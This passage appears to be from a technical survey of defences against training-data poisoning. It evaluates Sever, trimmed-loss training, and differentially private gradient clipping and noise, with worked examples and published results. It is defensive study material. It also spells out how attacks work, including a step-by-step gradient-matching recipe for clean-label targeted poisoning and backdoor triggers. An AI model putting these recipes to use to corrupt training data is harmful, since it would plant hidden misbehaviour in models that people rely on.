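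The second dataset recorded the biological activity of potential drugs, with 3,084 training examples and 410 features. The attack pushed a linear model towards predicting zero for every input. With 10% poison, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the competing methods and 1.23 without poison. Sever was only slightly better than the best alternative, but most of the other filters did worse than no filter because they removed mainly clean examples, which gave the remaining poison more influence.

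These results support the method more than they support the theorem. For linear regression, the theorem requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples, where d is the number of parameters. Ignoring constants, that is about a quadrillion examples for the drug data. For support vector machines, the theorem bounds the excess loss at the order of ε^(1/4), which is about 0.32 at 1% poison, again ignoring constants. This bound is weak, since a model that outputs zero for every email has a loss of only 1.

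### What the theorem assumes about clean data

The requirement for one clean set that behaves well at every parameter setting is stronger than it seems, because whether a clean example looks like an outlier can depend on where training has stopped. Suppose a model predicts w·x, the correct value of w is 2, and a clean example has x = 10 and y = 20. The example's gradient is zero at w = 2 but −100 at w = 1, where an example with x = 1 and y = 2 has a gradient of −1. Sever never restores an example it has removed. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the set of well-behaved examples changes from round to round, the filtering may never settle.

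Sever's analysis places conditions on each example separately to show that one set is enough. The difference between an example's loss and the average loss must be Lipschitz, meaning it changes no faster than some rate L as the parameters move, and smooth, meaning its gradient cannot change abruptly. Even simple models can break these conditions. If inputs follow a bell curve, their size has no upper limit, so no finite L covers every example, although the average loss may be well behaved.

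Gao and colleagues also found a mistake in the original calculation of how much data Sever needs. The published figure was on the order of dL²/(εσ²) examples, and the correction adds a term dL⁴/σ⁴. With 1,000 parameters (d), 1% of the data poisoned (ε) and L = 100σ, the requirement rises from about a billion examples to about 100 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets often have a very large spread in a few directions and little in many others. The bound σ has to cover the widest direction. If the gradients have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in all the others, σ is 10 instead of 1, and the guaranteed error at 1% poison rises from the order of 0.1 to the order of 1. An attacker can also hide poison along a narrow direction while the top singular vector points along the wide one, so the filter may remove unusual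 clean examples and leave the poison in place.

The experiments relied on information that a defender may lack. The researchers used uncorrupted data to choose the regularisation strength, a setting that keeps the model's parameters small, and used the true value of ε to decide how many examples to remove in each round. Ordinary validation cannot replace this information if the validation data are also poisoned, and estimating σ and ε from corrupted data is a separate problem.

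### Removing some of the assumptions

Gao and colleagues dropped both the single clean set and the limits on individual losses. Their algorithm again estimates the gradient at every step, but only at points on a fine grid over the possible parameter settings. At each step, it rounds the current parameters to the nearest grid point, estimates the mean gradient there with an outlier-resistant method, and uses that estimate to update the unrounded parameters. At the end, it returns the average of all the settings it has visited.

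The grid makes the proof easier because the clean gradients need to behave well only at a finite number of points, and a different set of examples can serve as the clean set at each one. Between grid points, the proof requires the average loss to be smooth, which is a much weaker condition than requiring every individual loss to be smooth. A variant of the algorithm also covers average losses with sharp corners.

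Let D be the largest distance between two allowed parameter settings and n the number of examples. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss of the final model exceeds the minimum by at most the order of

Dσ√ε + Dσ√(d/n)

The first term comes from poison and the second from ordinary sampling error. They are equal when n = d/ε, which is 100,000 examples for 1,000 parameters and 1% poison. Collecting much more data than that brings little benefit. Gao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better on every problem that meets the assumptions, except by constant and logarithmic factors. This result extends the argument about distant clean gradients from estimating a mean to training a model.

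Some of the original assumptions remain. The clean gradients must have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction and at every parameter setting, the average loss must be convex, and the parameters must stay within a bounded region. The algorithm also has to process the gradients of the whole dataset at every step, which Sever was designed to avoid.

### Deep networks

A deep network's loss is not convex, and its internal representation changes during training, so nobody can check in advance that clean gradients will have a limited spread. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested Sever on small networks anyway. Their attack, Gradient Canceling, starts from a set of parameters that gives poor accuracy and adjusts the inputs of the poisoned examples until their gradients cancel those of the clean data at those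 parameters. Ordinary training can then settle there because the average gradient is zero.

The table gives their results for a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy when trained on clean data. The amount of poison is measured relative to the clean data, so 10% means ten poisoned images for every hundred clean ones, or ε = 9.1%. In the "realistic range" rows, the attacker kept every input value within the range found in the clean images.

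| Poison | Accuracy lost without a defence (points) | Accuracy lost with Sever (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, any values | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| 3%, realistic range | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 10%, any values | 20.1 | 16.6 |
| 10%, realistic range | 12.5 | 11.3 |

Sever helped in every case, but recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. With 10% poison in the realistic range, Sever recovered only about a tenth. Less extreme poison does less damage but is harder to separate from clean data. Lu and colleagues did not design the attack to evade Sever, so an adaptive attack might do more harm.

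Sever is also hard to run on larger networks because it needs the gradient of every example at once, as Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision*. For 60,000 images and a network with only a million parameters, storing these gradients takes about 240 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and Sever must then find their top singular vector. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each example using the others in its batch, makes it hard to obtain separate gradients for individual examples.

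Liu and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation but assumes that the attacker can change only labels. In the one-parameter model, the gradient is x(wx − y), and changing y alters only the factor (wx − y). More generally, for a model with a single output, a false label can rescale or reverse an example's gradient but cannot otherwise change its direction. The method therefore examines only the part of the gradient that comes from the final prediction error. In each batch, it drops the examples for which this part is largest and averages the gradients of the rest. The guaranteed error is then of order ε instead of √ε, provided that the rest of the gradient stays bounded.

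In their tests on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy from 63% with ordinary training to 79% when 30% of the labels were wrong at random, and from 48% to 71% when 45% were wrong systematically, with one class mislabelled as another. These large gains are for label errors. An attacker who changes the images can point the gradients in any direction, so the guarantee does not cover clean-label attacks.

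### Rare groups

Clean examples can also have unusual gradients. Suppose 1% of them belong to a group whose gradients lie 20 units from the mean, while the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The group adds about 4 to the variance in its direction. If the defender sets σ to 1, the filter will probably remove much of the group. Raising σ to a little over 2 protects the group but roughly doubles the damage that poison can do.

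Average accuracy can hide this problem. On the drug data with small amounts of poison, every filter gave a lower error than training on the uncorrupted data with no filter. Diakonikolas and colleagues attribute this to a few natural outliers that the filters also removed. If those outliers had been the only examples from some group of patients, the model could have become less accurate for that group even as its average accuracy improved. Sever's proof doesn't rule this out, since it allows the loss of ten clean examples for each poisoned one, enough to remove a small group completely.

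Methods that protect minority groups often give more weight to examples with a high loss, while many outlier-resistant methods ignore the same examples. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) proposes resolving this conflict by clustering gradients to tell minority groups from outliers. Members of a group should have gradients that point in similar directions, while outliers' gradients should be isolated. Such isolation is plausible for accidental errors, but Sever relies on the opposite assumption about attackers, whose examples do the most damage when their gradients align. A coordinated attack could therefore be mistaken for a minority group.

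In theory, a training method can pursue both aims. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) trains a model to do well under the worst reweighting of the clean data, even when an attacker has corrupted a share ε of the examples. This reweighting gives more weight to groups the model handles badly. The extra error is again of the order of σ√ε. The proof still requires the clean data to have limited spread, so a group can be rare or very unusual, but not so unusual for its size that the spread exceeds that limit.

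## Fitting only the examples with the lowest loss

Sever needs a gradient for every example, which takes a lot of computation for large models. The loss is a single number per example, and ordinary training already computes it. If poison contradicts the pattern in the clean data, a model that has learned the pattern should fit the poison badly. A defender could therefore train only on the examples with the lowest loss.

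Trimmed-loss training turns this idea into an objective. It looks for the parameters θ and the set S of (1 − ε)n examples that together give the smallest value of

Σ ℓᵢ(θ), summed over the examples i in S

where ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss of example i. Trying every possible set is hopeless, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 90 examples out of 100. Practical methods alternate between the two unknowns:

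1. Fit the model to a starting set, either the whole dataset or a random part of it.
2. Compute the loss of every example, including those left out, and keep the (1 − ε)n examples with the smallest losses.
3. Fit the model again to the examples just kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the kept set stops changing.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose a model predicts y as w·x, and the training data has five clean points with x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and y = 2x, so the correct w is 2. An attacker adds a sixth point. The defender knows that one of the six points is poison and keeps five. The w that minimises squared loss is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x².

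Suppose the poison is an obvious outlier at x = 3, y = 22. Fitting all six points gives w = 176/64 = 2.75. The errors on the clean points are at most 3.75, while the error on the poison is 13.75. The defender drops the poison and refits, which gives w = 2. In round two, every clean point has an error of zero and the poison has an error of 16, so the defender keeps the same five points and training stops.

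Suppose the attacker places the poison at x = 15, y = 2 instead. Because its x is so large, it has a strong influence on the fit, and fitting the six points gives w = 140/280 = 0.5.

| Point | Error in round one (w = 0.5) | Error in round two (w = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| x = 2, y = 4 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| x = 3, y = 6 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| x = 4, y = 8 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| x = 5, y = 10 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
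| x = 15, y = 2 (poison) | 5.5 | 3.3 |

In round one, the clean point at x = 5 has the largest error, so the defender drops it. Refitting gives w = 90/255, or about 0.35. In round two, the same clean point fits even worse and the poison fits better, so training stops. Without the defence, w would have been 0.5, which is closer to the correct value.

The alternating procedure got stuck, but the objective is sound, because the five clean points have a total loss of zero at w = 2 and no other choice does as well. Starting from five points chosen at random would help only if they excluded the poisoned point, which has a one-in-six chance of happening. With 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, a random 900 will practically never exclude them all.

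### TRIM and its guarantee

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, applied this procedure to linear regression and called it TRIM. They proved that it always stops, because the loss of the kept set never rises from one round to the next and there are only finitely many possible sets.

They also proved a bound on the error. Suppose k of the n examples are poison, and let E be the average squared error on the clean data of a model fitted to the clean data alone. The set of all n − k clean examples is one of the candidates for S, so the best solution has a total loss of at most (n − k)E. That solution keeps n − k examples, of which at least n − 2k must be clean. On those clean examples, the average error is therefore at most

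E · (n − k) / (n − 2k)

With 100 clean and 20 poisoned examples, this is 1.25E. The bound needs no assumption about how the clean data are distributed or where the attacker puts the poison, only that clean examples outnumber poison. (If the model has a penalty on large parameters, the bound includes that penalty too.)

However, the bound applies to the best solution of the objective, which TRIM may not find. In the six-point example, E is zero, so the best solution fits at least four clean points exactly, but TRIM ended at w = 0.35. The bound also leaves out up to k clean examples, on which the model's error can be arbitrarily large. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on the covered examples should be close to the error on all the clean data when poison is scarce. That would be reasonable if the covered examples were a random subset, but they are the clean examples that the model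 happens to fit.

TRIM did much better in experiments than this might suggest. Jagielski and colleagues attacked models that predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans and house prices, at poisoning rates of 4% to 20%. At 20%, the attack changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half of the patients. On the house data, it multiplied the squared error of one standard model by 60. Huber regression, which reduces the influence of large errors without removing any examples, roughly tripled that error. TRIM's error was never more than 1% above the unpoisoned model's, and it ran in 0.02 seconds on the house data.

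The tests favoured TRIM because it received the exact number of poisoned examples and because the attacks were designed to cause maximum damage, without also keeping the loss on the poisoned examples low.

### Trimming in deep networks

A large network can eventually fit nearly every training example, poisoned or not, and the loss then does little to distinguish them. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) reports that networks tend to fit clean examples sooner. Its method, iterative trimmed loss minimisation, therefore cuts training short in the first few rounds, trims the examples with the highest loss and restarts from fresh parameters. Later rounds train the network fully.

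On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels systematically wrong, the method raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. A network trained on only the correctly labelled images reached 90%. With 70% of the labels wrong at random, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%.

Shen and Sanghavi also tested backdoor attacks, in which they stamped a small mark on 250 images from one class and labelled them as another. Ordinary training gave attack success rates of 96% to 98%. Trimming 2% of the data in each round cut these rates to between 0.1% and 1.3%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most half a percentage point. The defence worked poorly without early stopping.

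The poison in these tests had wrong labels, so it contradicted what the network was learning from the other images. Clean-label poison does not necessarily contradict it. For example, a correctly labelled cat in a computer-generated hat may have no higher loss than any other cat. Some triggers are even easier to learn than ordinary features, and some defences treat unusually low loss early in training as a sign of poisoning.

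The method's guarantee covers linear models whose inputs the attacker cannot change. If the clean share of the data is high enough, and the defender keeps less than that share, each round at least halves the distance to the correct parameters, apart from an error caused by noise in the labels. That error does not vanish as the dataset grows. The guarantee does not cover the six-point example, because the attacker there chose the input x = 15.

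### Guessing ε wrong

A defender rarely knows how much of the data is poison. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, added 4% poison to the three datasets from TRIM's original evaluation and ran TRIM with guesses for the poison rate ε from 0% to 10%. Test error rose when the guess was too low, because poison stayed in the training set, and also when it was too high, because TRIM removed clean examples that carried useful information.

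Shen and Sanghavi measured how much accuracy is lost by trimming more examples than necessary. They used a small set of handwritten digits and gave some of the labels systematic errors. The table shows the accuracy in per cent.

| Wrong labels | No trimming | 5 points too much | 10 points too much | 15 points too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66.7 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 79.8 |
| 30% | 80.7 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
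| 20% | 89.9 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 |
| 10% | 92.4 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 |

When many labels were wrong, trimming was far better than no defence, even with a poor guess of how many examples to trim. When 10% were wrong, trimming 20% did more harm than the wrong labels did. Most realistic attacks poison less than 10% of the data, so a defender who trims too much may reduce accuracy more than the attack could have.

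Overestimating the number of poisoned points does not guarantee that the defender removes them. In the six-point example, the two points with the largest errors are the clean ones at x = 4 and x = 5, so a defender who drops two points drops those. Refitting then lowers w to 0.24, further from the correct value than before.

Knowing where the data came from can help a defender choose ε. The warfarin dataset has 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of it on average, so a defender worried about one dishonest contributor might set ε at about 2%. That would be too low if several contributors colluded. Müller and colleagues instead proposed iTrim, which runs TRIM with a series of guesses for ε and searches for the best one. They report that it effectively countered the attacks they tried on 26 datasets.

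### Poison that fits well

Even if the defender knows ε exactly, this defence works only if poison has a higher loss than clean data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) shows how an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples so that their loss is no higher.

Fitting one isolated bad example barely reduces a model's total training loss, but if 100 poisoned examples sit close together, fitting one of them fits them all. Training therefore strongly favours fitting the cluster, which lowers the loss of every example in it. Koh and colleagues studied common linear classifiers with two classes, where the defender accepts any example within a fixed region of a suitable shape. They proved that any model an attacker can produce with varied poison can also be produced with copies of just two examples, one per class, without increasing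 the number of poisoned examples. The attacker can add a little random noise so that the copies aren't exact duplicates.

Their attacks can also directly control the loss of the poisoned examples. The attacker first picks decoy parameters, which give high error on test data but a fairly low loss on the clean training data. The attacker can find them, for example, by training a model on the clean data plus copies of test examples with flipped labels. The attacker then searches for poison whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at the decoy parameters, much as Gradient Canceling does, and requires each poisoned example to have a low loss there. If the attack works, the defender's model ends up close to the decoy, so the poisoned examples have a low loss and don't stand out from the clean data.

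With three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews. They reached these levels against each of five filters, including one that removed the 5% of examples with the highest loss in each class. But an attack of this kind with the same amount of poison barely affected a classifier that distinguished the digits 1 and 7, which are easy to separate.

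The attacker in these tests knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. The loss filter also made only one pass, whereas trimmed-loss training reconsiders every example in each round. Repetition can help if an early round removes enough poison for the fit to recover. But if the poison already fits better than some clean examples, trimming removes those clean examples and the poison's share of the remaining data rises, as it did with the six points. Sever also outperformed loss-based removal on the Enron data.

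### Stealth without knowing the defence

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (January 2026), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues studied how well an attacker could do without knowing which defence the victim used. The attacker had the training data, knew the type of model, and optimised the poison against a model with no defence.

The attacker trades off two objectives, the damage to the model and the risk of detection, by maximising

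λ · damage − (1 − λ) · risk

Damage is the poisoned model's squared error on clean validation data. The researchers define risk using two lines parallel to the line fitted to the clean data, one above and one below, each a typical clean error away from it. Risk is the poison's average squared distance from the upper line multiplied by its average squared distance from the lower one. Poison that lies along either line has zero risk, so minimising risk moves the poison to the edge of the normal scatter, where it can still shift the fit. The researchers rescale both objectives so that neither dominates. At λ = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at λ = 0.1 mostly about stealth.

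The researchers tested linear regression on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, and small neural networks on the first two. Poison made up 0% to 45% of the training data. Shares as high as 45% would be unusual for data from the web, but they argue that such shares are plausible for networks of sensors, where one vulnerability can expose many identical devices.

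TRIM, Sever and Huber regression performed poorly. Even at λ = 1, some of these defences helped only when there was little poison, for example below 15%, and otherwise raised the error above that of an undefended model. At λ = 0.1, most did more harm than good. The stealthy attacks got past the defences but did less damage to an undefended model than the blunt ones. The neural networks were harder to defend than the linear models.

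These results somewhat overstate the weakness of the defences. The researchers set the methods that need a rejection rate to discard 40% of the examples, however much poison there was. At 10% poison, TRIM therefore had to discard clean examples making up at least 30% of the dataset. This excessive trimming, rather than the poison's stealth, may have caused some of the harm.

A simulated example avoided that problem by giving TRIM the exact number of poisoned points. TRIM filtered out the poison when it made up 20% of the data but started to miss some at around 24%. According to the researchers, enough poison shifts the fitted line so far that the clean points no longer have smaller errors than the poisoned ones.

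They also tested two other defences, Proda and DUTI. Proda fits many models to small random groups of examples, trims the data around each and keeps the model with the lowest error. Much like TRIM, it worked well with little poison and badly with a lot. DUTI, which uses a small set of trusted examples, generally worked well but did poorly on house prices.

BayesClean, a defence proposed in the same paper, needs no estimate of ε. It fits a form of linear regression that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and it rejects points that lie too far outside the predicted range. Poison that is inconsistent with the clean data widens this range, so the filter becomes more lenient as the poison increases and is less likely to discard clean points instead of poison. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences once poison exceeded roughly 20% to 30% of the data, even against stealthy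 attacks. The attacker did not know about BayesClean either, so its performance against an adaptive attack is unknown.

### Who loses out when there is no attack

If a dataset contains no poison and the defender sets ε to 5%, every trimmed example is clean. The trimmed examples are those the current model fits worst, which tend to be hard or rare.

Suppose 95% of the examples belong to a common group and 5% to a rare one, and the model has a separate parameter for each group's output. Both groups start with the same error. The average gradient for each parameter is proportional to the size of its group, so with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the common group's error by 0.905 and the rare group's by 0.995. After 50 steps, the common group's error has fallen to 0.7% of its starting value, but the rare group's is still at 78%. A defender who then trims the 5% of examples with the highest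 loss removes the whole rare group. Later rounds do not train the rare group's parameter, so its loss stays high and it is trimmed every time.

As with Sever on the drug data, average accuracy can hide such a loss. In Shen and Sanghavi's backdoor tests, each round removed 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, at least 750 of them clean, yet average accuracy barely changed. Their theorem rules out the problem by assuming that any sufficiently large part of the dataset contains plenty of information about every parameter. That assumption fails when only a small group of examples has a particular feature, because the defender could trim all of them.

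Training for longer before trimming would give the model time to learn the rare group, but it would also give a large network time to memorise the poisoned examples.

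## Clipping each example's gradient and adding noise

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits how far any single example can move the model, then adds random noise to obscure the influence that remains. Unlike Sever and trimmed-loss training, it isn't meant to tell poisoned data from clean data. It was designed to protect the people whose records appear in training data, and was later used against poisoning.

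Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of m examples and compute the gradient of each one separately.
2. Scale down every gradient longer than a limit C, the clipping norm, so that its length is exactly C. Leave shorter gradients alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add noise to each number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation sC, where s is the noise multiplier.
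4. Divide by m and move the parameters as usual.

With clipped gradients c₁ to cₘ, noise z and step size α, the update is

θ ← θ − α · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ + z) / m

In the ten-example batch from the start, one step with clipping at C = 1 moved w from 1 to 1.08. With s = 1, the noise changes the average gradient by about 0.1 and the step by about 0.01. If training continues on the same ten examples with clipping but no noise, w settles at about 1.89, compared with −0.75 under ordinary training. At 1.89, the nine clean gradients of −0.11 cancel the single poisoned gradient, which is clipped to 1.

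The limit applies to each example, so an attacker can get around it by adding more poisoned examples. Five copies of the poison lower w to 1.44. Ten copies outnumber the nine clean examples and lower w to about −1.

In large models, the noise can also be much larger than the summed gradients. With a million parameters and s = 1, the noise vector is about 1,000C long, while the sum of 250 clipped gradients is at most 250C long. The noise points in a new direction at every step, so much of it cancels over a long run, but the model usually loses some accuracy.

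### What differential privacy guarantees

Because of the noise, training twice on the same data gives two different models. A dataset therefore determines a probability for each possible model. Training is differentially private if changing one example barely shifts those probabilities. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set of models,

P(model from D is in the set) ≤ exp(ε_DP) · P(model from D′ is in the set) + δ

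The privacy parameter ε_DP limits how much changing one example can shift the probability of an outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε_DP = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one example can raise a probability of 10% to at most 11.1%. With ε_DP = 8, the probability can be multiplied by up to almost 3,000, so the limit hardly constrains anything.

Clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee. With noise, ε_DP depends on the noise multiplier, the batch size and the number of steps. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, trained small networks with 24 passes over 6,000 images of clothing, in batches of 250. A noise multiplier of 5.02 gave ε_DP = 1, and 1.01 gave ε_DP = 8.

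### A bound on what poison can achieve

Poisoning one example is a way of changing one example, so the privacy guarantee also limits the attacker. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out how much. Let the attacker's cost be a number, zero or higher, that measures how far the trained model is from the one the attacker wants, and let J be its average over the randomness of training. If δ = 0 and the attacker changes at most k examples, then

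J(poisoned data) ≥ exp(−k · ε_DP) · J(clean data)

The proof changes the dataset one example at a time. After each change, the probability of any outcome is at least exp(−ε_DP) times its previous value, so the same bound holds for the average cost. After k changes, the average cost is at least exp(−kε_DP) times its original value.

With ε_DP = 0.1, ten poisoned examples cannot reduce the attacker's cost below 37% of its original value, and fifty cannot reduce it below 0.7%. With ε_DP = 8, the lower limit is 0.03% for a single poisoned example, which is no protection in practice.

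A second version of the theorem limits the attacker's gains and is more useful for rare outcomes. Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of misclassifying a chosen image in the way the attacker wants. With ε_DP = 0.1, ten poisoned examples can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With 46 poisoned examples, the limit is close to 100%.

The theorem assumes nothing about the clean data. The attacker may know the whole dataset and the algorithm, and may alter, add or delete examples in any way, but must not know the random noise in advance. The guarantee depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, so 50 of them weaken it equally in small and large datasets if ε_DP is the same. The guarantee is also only relative to a private model trained on clean data, which may itself perform poorly.

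DP-SGD satisfies differential privacy only with δ above zero, which gives a weaker lower bound on the attacker's cost. This bound holds only if the cost has an upper limit, and enough poison can bring it down to zero. If the cost starts at its upper limit, ε_DP = 0.1 and δ is one in 100,000, the bound reaches zero with 93 poisoned examples.

The same limit applies to small groups of honest examples as to small groups of poison. Suppose a model trained without the five photos of the rare bird names the bird correctly 10% of the time. With ε_DP = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding all five can raise that to at most 16.5%.

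Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners that added noise to the loss function or the finished model instead of to each gradient. On a dataset of 1,598 wines with ε_DP = 1, altering 100 examples substantially raised the predicted quality of a bad wine. The theorem could not have ruled this out, since exp(−100) is practically zero. The attacks generally did less damage than the theorem allows, and Ma and colleagues could not tell whether the bound was too loose or their attacks too weak.

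### From a bound to a certificate

The same reasoning can certify individual predictions. Suppose a defender trains many models on the same data with fresh noise each time, and 90% of them classify a photo as a dog. With ε_DP = 0.1 and δ = 0, 16 poisoned examples can multiply the other 10% by at most 4.95, to 49.5%, so "dog" keeps its majority. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data gives similar guarantees, but here every model sees the whole dataset.

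Real certificates for DP-SGD use finer accounting. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces the single pair of ε_DP and δ with a curve that gives the smallest δ for every ε_DP. It also treats additions and removals of training examples separately, because an attack with ten additions has a different effect from one with five additions and five removals. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this method certified higher accuracy than earlier accounting for DP-SGD. The paper also found a gap in a 2023 analysis by Liu and others, which did not account for the combined effect of several poisoned examples in one step.

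In a backdoor attack, the attacker also changes the test input, so the defender adds noise to that input as well. The certificate then holds for triggers below a stated size. It still requires training many models, and both the noise and longer training reduce what it can certify.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, use a related method without private gradients. They train on random subsets of the data and add noise to the inputs and labels. Their certificates can then be based on limits to both how many examples the attacker changes and how much each one changes.

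### Do poisoned gradients look different?

The theorem gives only a weak guarantee at the noise levels that keep a model accurate. DP-SGD may still help in practice, because if poisoned examples produce larger gradients than clean ones, clipping shrinks the poisoned gradients more.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared poisoned and clean gradients on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. In one test they blended pictures of coats into pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". In another they put a white square on 1% of the images and labelled those images "coat". The poisoned gradients were larger than the clean ones, and for the blended images they also pointed in roughly the opposite direction.

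With the white square, however, the difference faded during training. Once the model had learned the trigger, it had little left to learn from the poisoned examples, so their gradients shrank. Clipping can therefore affect this kind of backdoor only while the model is still learning it.

Hong and colleagues proposed "gradient shaping", meaning any method that reduces the differences in size and direction between poisoned and clean gradients. They tested DP-SGD and a variant built on another common optimiser. They chose settings for accuracy, ignored the resulting ε_DP, and often used little or no noise. Any protection they found therefore came from how these attacks behave, not from the theorem.

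Results against indiscriminate attacks were mixed. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate dresses from coats, with 40 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. Poisoned images with flipped labels reduced accuracy by 2.8% under ordinary training. Clipping at C = 4 limited the drop to 1.1%, and adding noise did not reduce it further.

A stronger attack by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang reduced the undefended model's accuracy by 17.8%. Clipping at C = 2 increased the drop to 21.7%. The poison consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. The model fitted these few points early, and the clean data could then barely move the decision boundary. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic because the copies are conspicuous, but Koh and colleagues showed that an attacker can disguise copies with a little random noise.

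The researchers also ran clean-label targeted attacks, in which the attacker knew the model and poisoned the data used to retrain it. The table gives some of their results, with accuracy lost shown as a share of the undefended model's accuracy. The purchase data records which products customers bought.

| Attack | Defence | Success without defence | Success with defence | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
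| One poison, purchase data | Clipping | 47% | 9% | Under 10% |
| One poison, CIFAR-10 | Clipping | 50% | 21% | 48% |
| One poison, CIFAR-10 | Clipping and noise | 50% | 21% | 15% |
| Several poisons, purchase data | Clipping | 100% | Over 94% | About 1% |
| Several poisons, purchase data | Clipping and noise | 100% | 7% | 75% |

On Fashion-MNIST, clipping with noise stopped the single-poison attack completely and reduced accuracy by less than 10%. Clipping alone raised the number of poisons the attacker needed from about one to about five, but it rarely prevented attacks that used several. The poisons' clipped gradients still pointed in the same direction and added up, like those of the copies in the ten-example batch. Enough noise to mask them also masked most of the signal from the clean data. DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, even as the clean gradients shrink.

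On the purchase data, training a model ordinarily and using DP-SGD only to retrain it cut the success rate of single-poison attacks from 47% to 18% and of attacks with several poisons from 100% to 62%.

### Poison designed for clipping

Existing attacks tend to produce large gradients, but an attacker who expects clipping can design poison that doesn't. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea designed such an attack, ClipBKD, to measure how private DP-SGD is. If an observer can tell from a trained model whether its training data contained the poison, the poison must have influenced the model, and this puts a lower bound on the true ε_DP.

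An ordinary backdoor worked poorly for this. On the clothing images, with clipping but no noise, it gave a lower limit of at most 0.11, even though the theory permits any value. The backdoor relied on a large gradient, which clipping shrank.

ClipBKD instead looks for a direction in which the poison will meet little resistance:

1. Find the direction in which the clean inputs vary least.
2. Create an input that points in that direction and has about the same length as the clean inputs.
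3. Give it the label that a trained model considers least likely.
4. Insert k copies.

In a linear classifier, an example's gradient is its input multiplied by a number. Clean inputs have almost no component in the chosen direction, so their gradients don't cancel or mask those of the poisoned examples, which therefore have a detectable effect even when they are small.

Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 models with at most eight copies of the poison and 500 without it. With clipping, no noise and the same starting parameters every time, they could tell the two groups apart perfectly, so clipping alone had not hidden the poison. The limit they established was 4.54, the highest possible with 500 trials.

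Adding noise in the same setting lowered the limits to between 0.71 and 0.89 at a theoretical ε_DP of 4, and to about 0.13 to 0.15 at an ε_DP of 1. These models reached 96% to 98% training accuracy at every noise level, although the task was only to distinguish T-shirts from trousers. Random starting parameters also helped to mask the poison on this task, but less so on the purchase data.

The test measured influence on the model's output for one artificial input, not whether an attacker could make the model misclassify a real photo. It disproves the idea that clipping neutralises poison, but it doesn't show how much harm the poison would do.

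### Matching a gradient's direction

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, built a clean-label attack that does cause chosen photos to be misclassified, and it depends on the direction of gradients more than their size. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify one particular photo of an otter as a dog. The simplest way would be to add the photo to the training data labelled "dog", but a person checking the labels would notice. The attacker instead makes ordinary dog photos produce a similar gradient:

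1. Take a network trained on clean data and compute the gradient that the otter photo would give if its label were "dog".
2. Choose some dog photos from the training set.
3. Adjust their pixels slightly so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as the otter's.

Clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction. On CIFAR-10, one attack altered 1% of the training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. It succeeded about 90% of the time against networks trained from scratch, and accuracy on other images stayed at about 92%.

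Adding enough noise to the gradients to bring the attack's success rate below 15% also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Geiping and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the noise level. This attacker imitated the defence while adjusting the pixels, clipping the poison's gradient and adding fresh noise to it at every evaluation. Poison prepared this way was more effective against the noisy training, although the researchers describe the method as naive.

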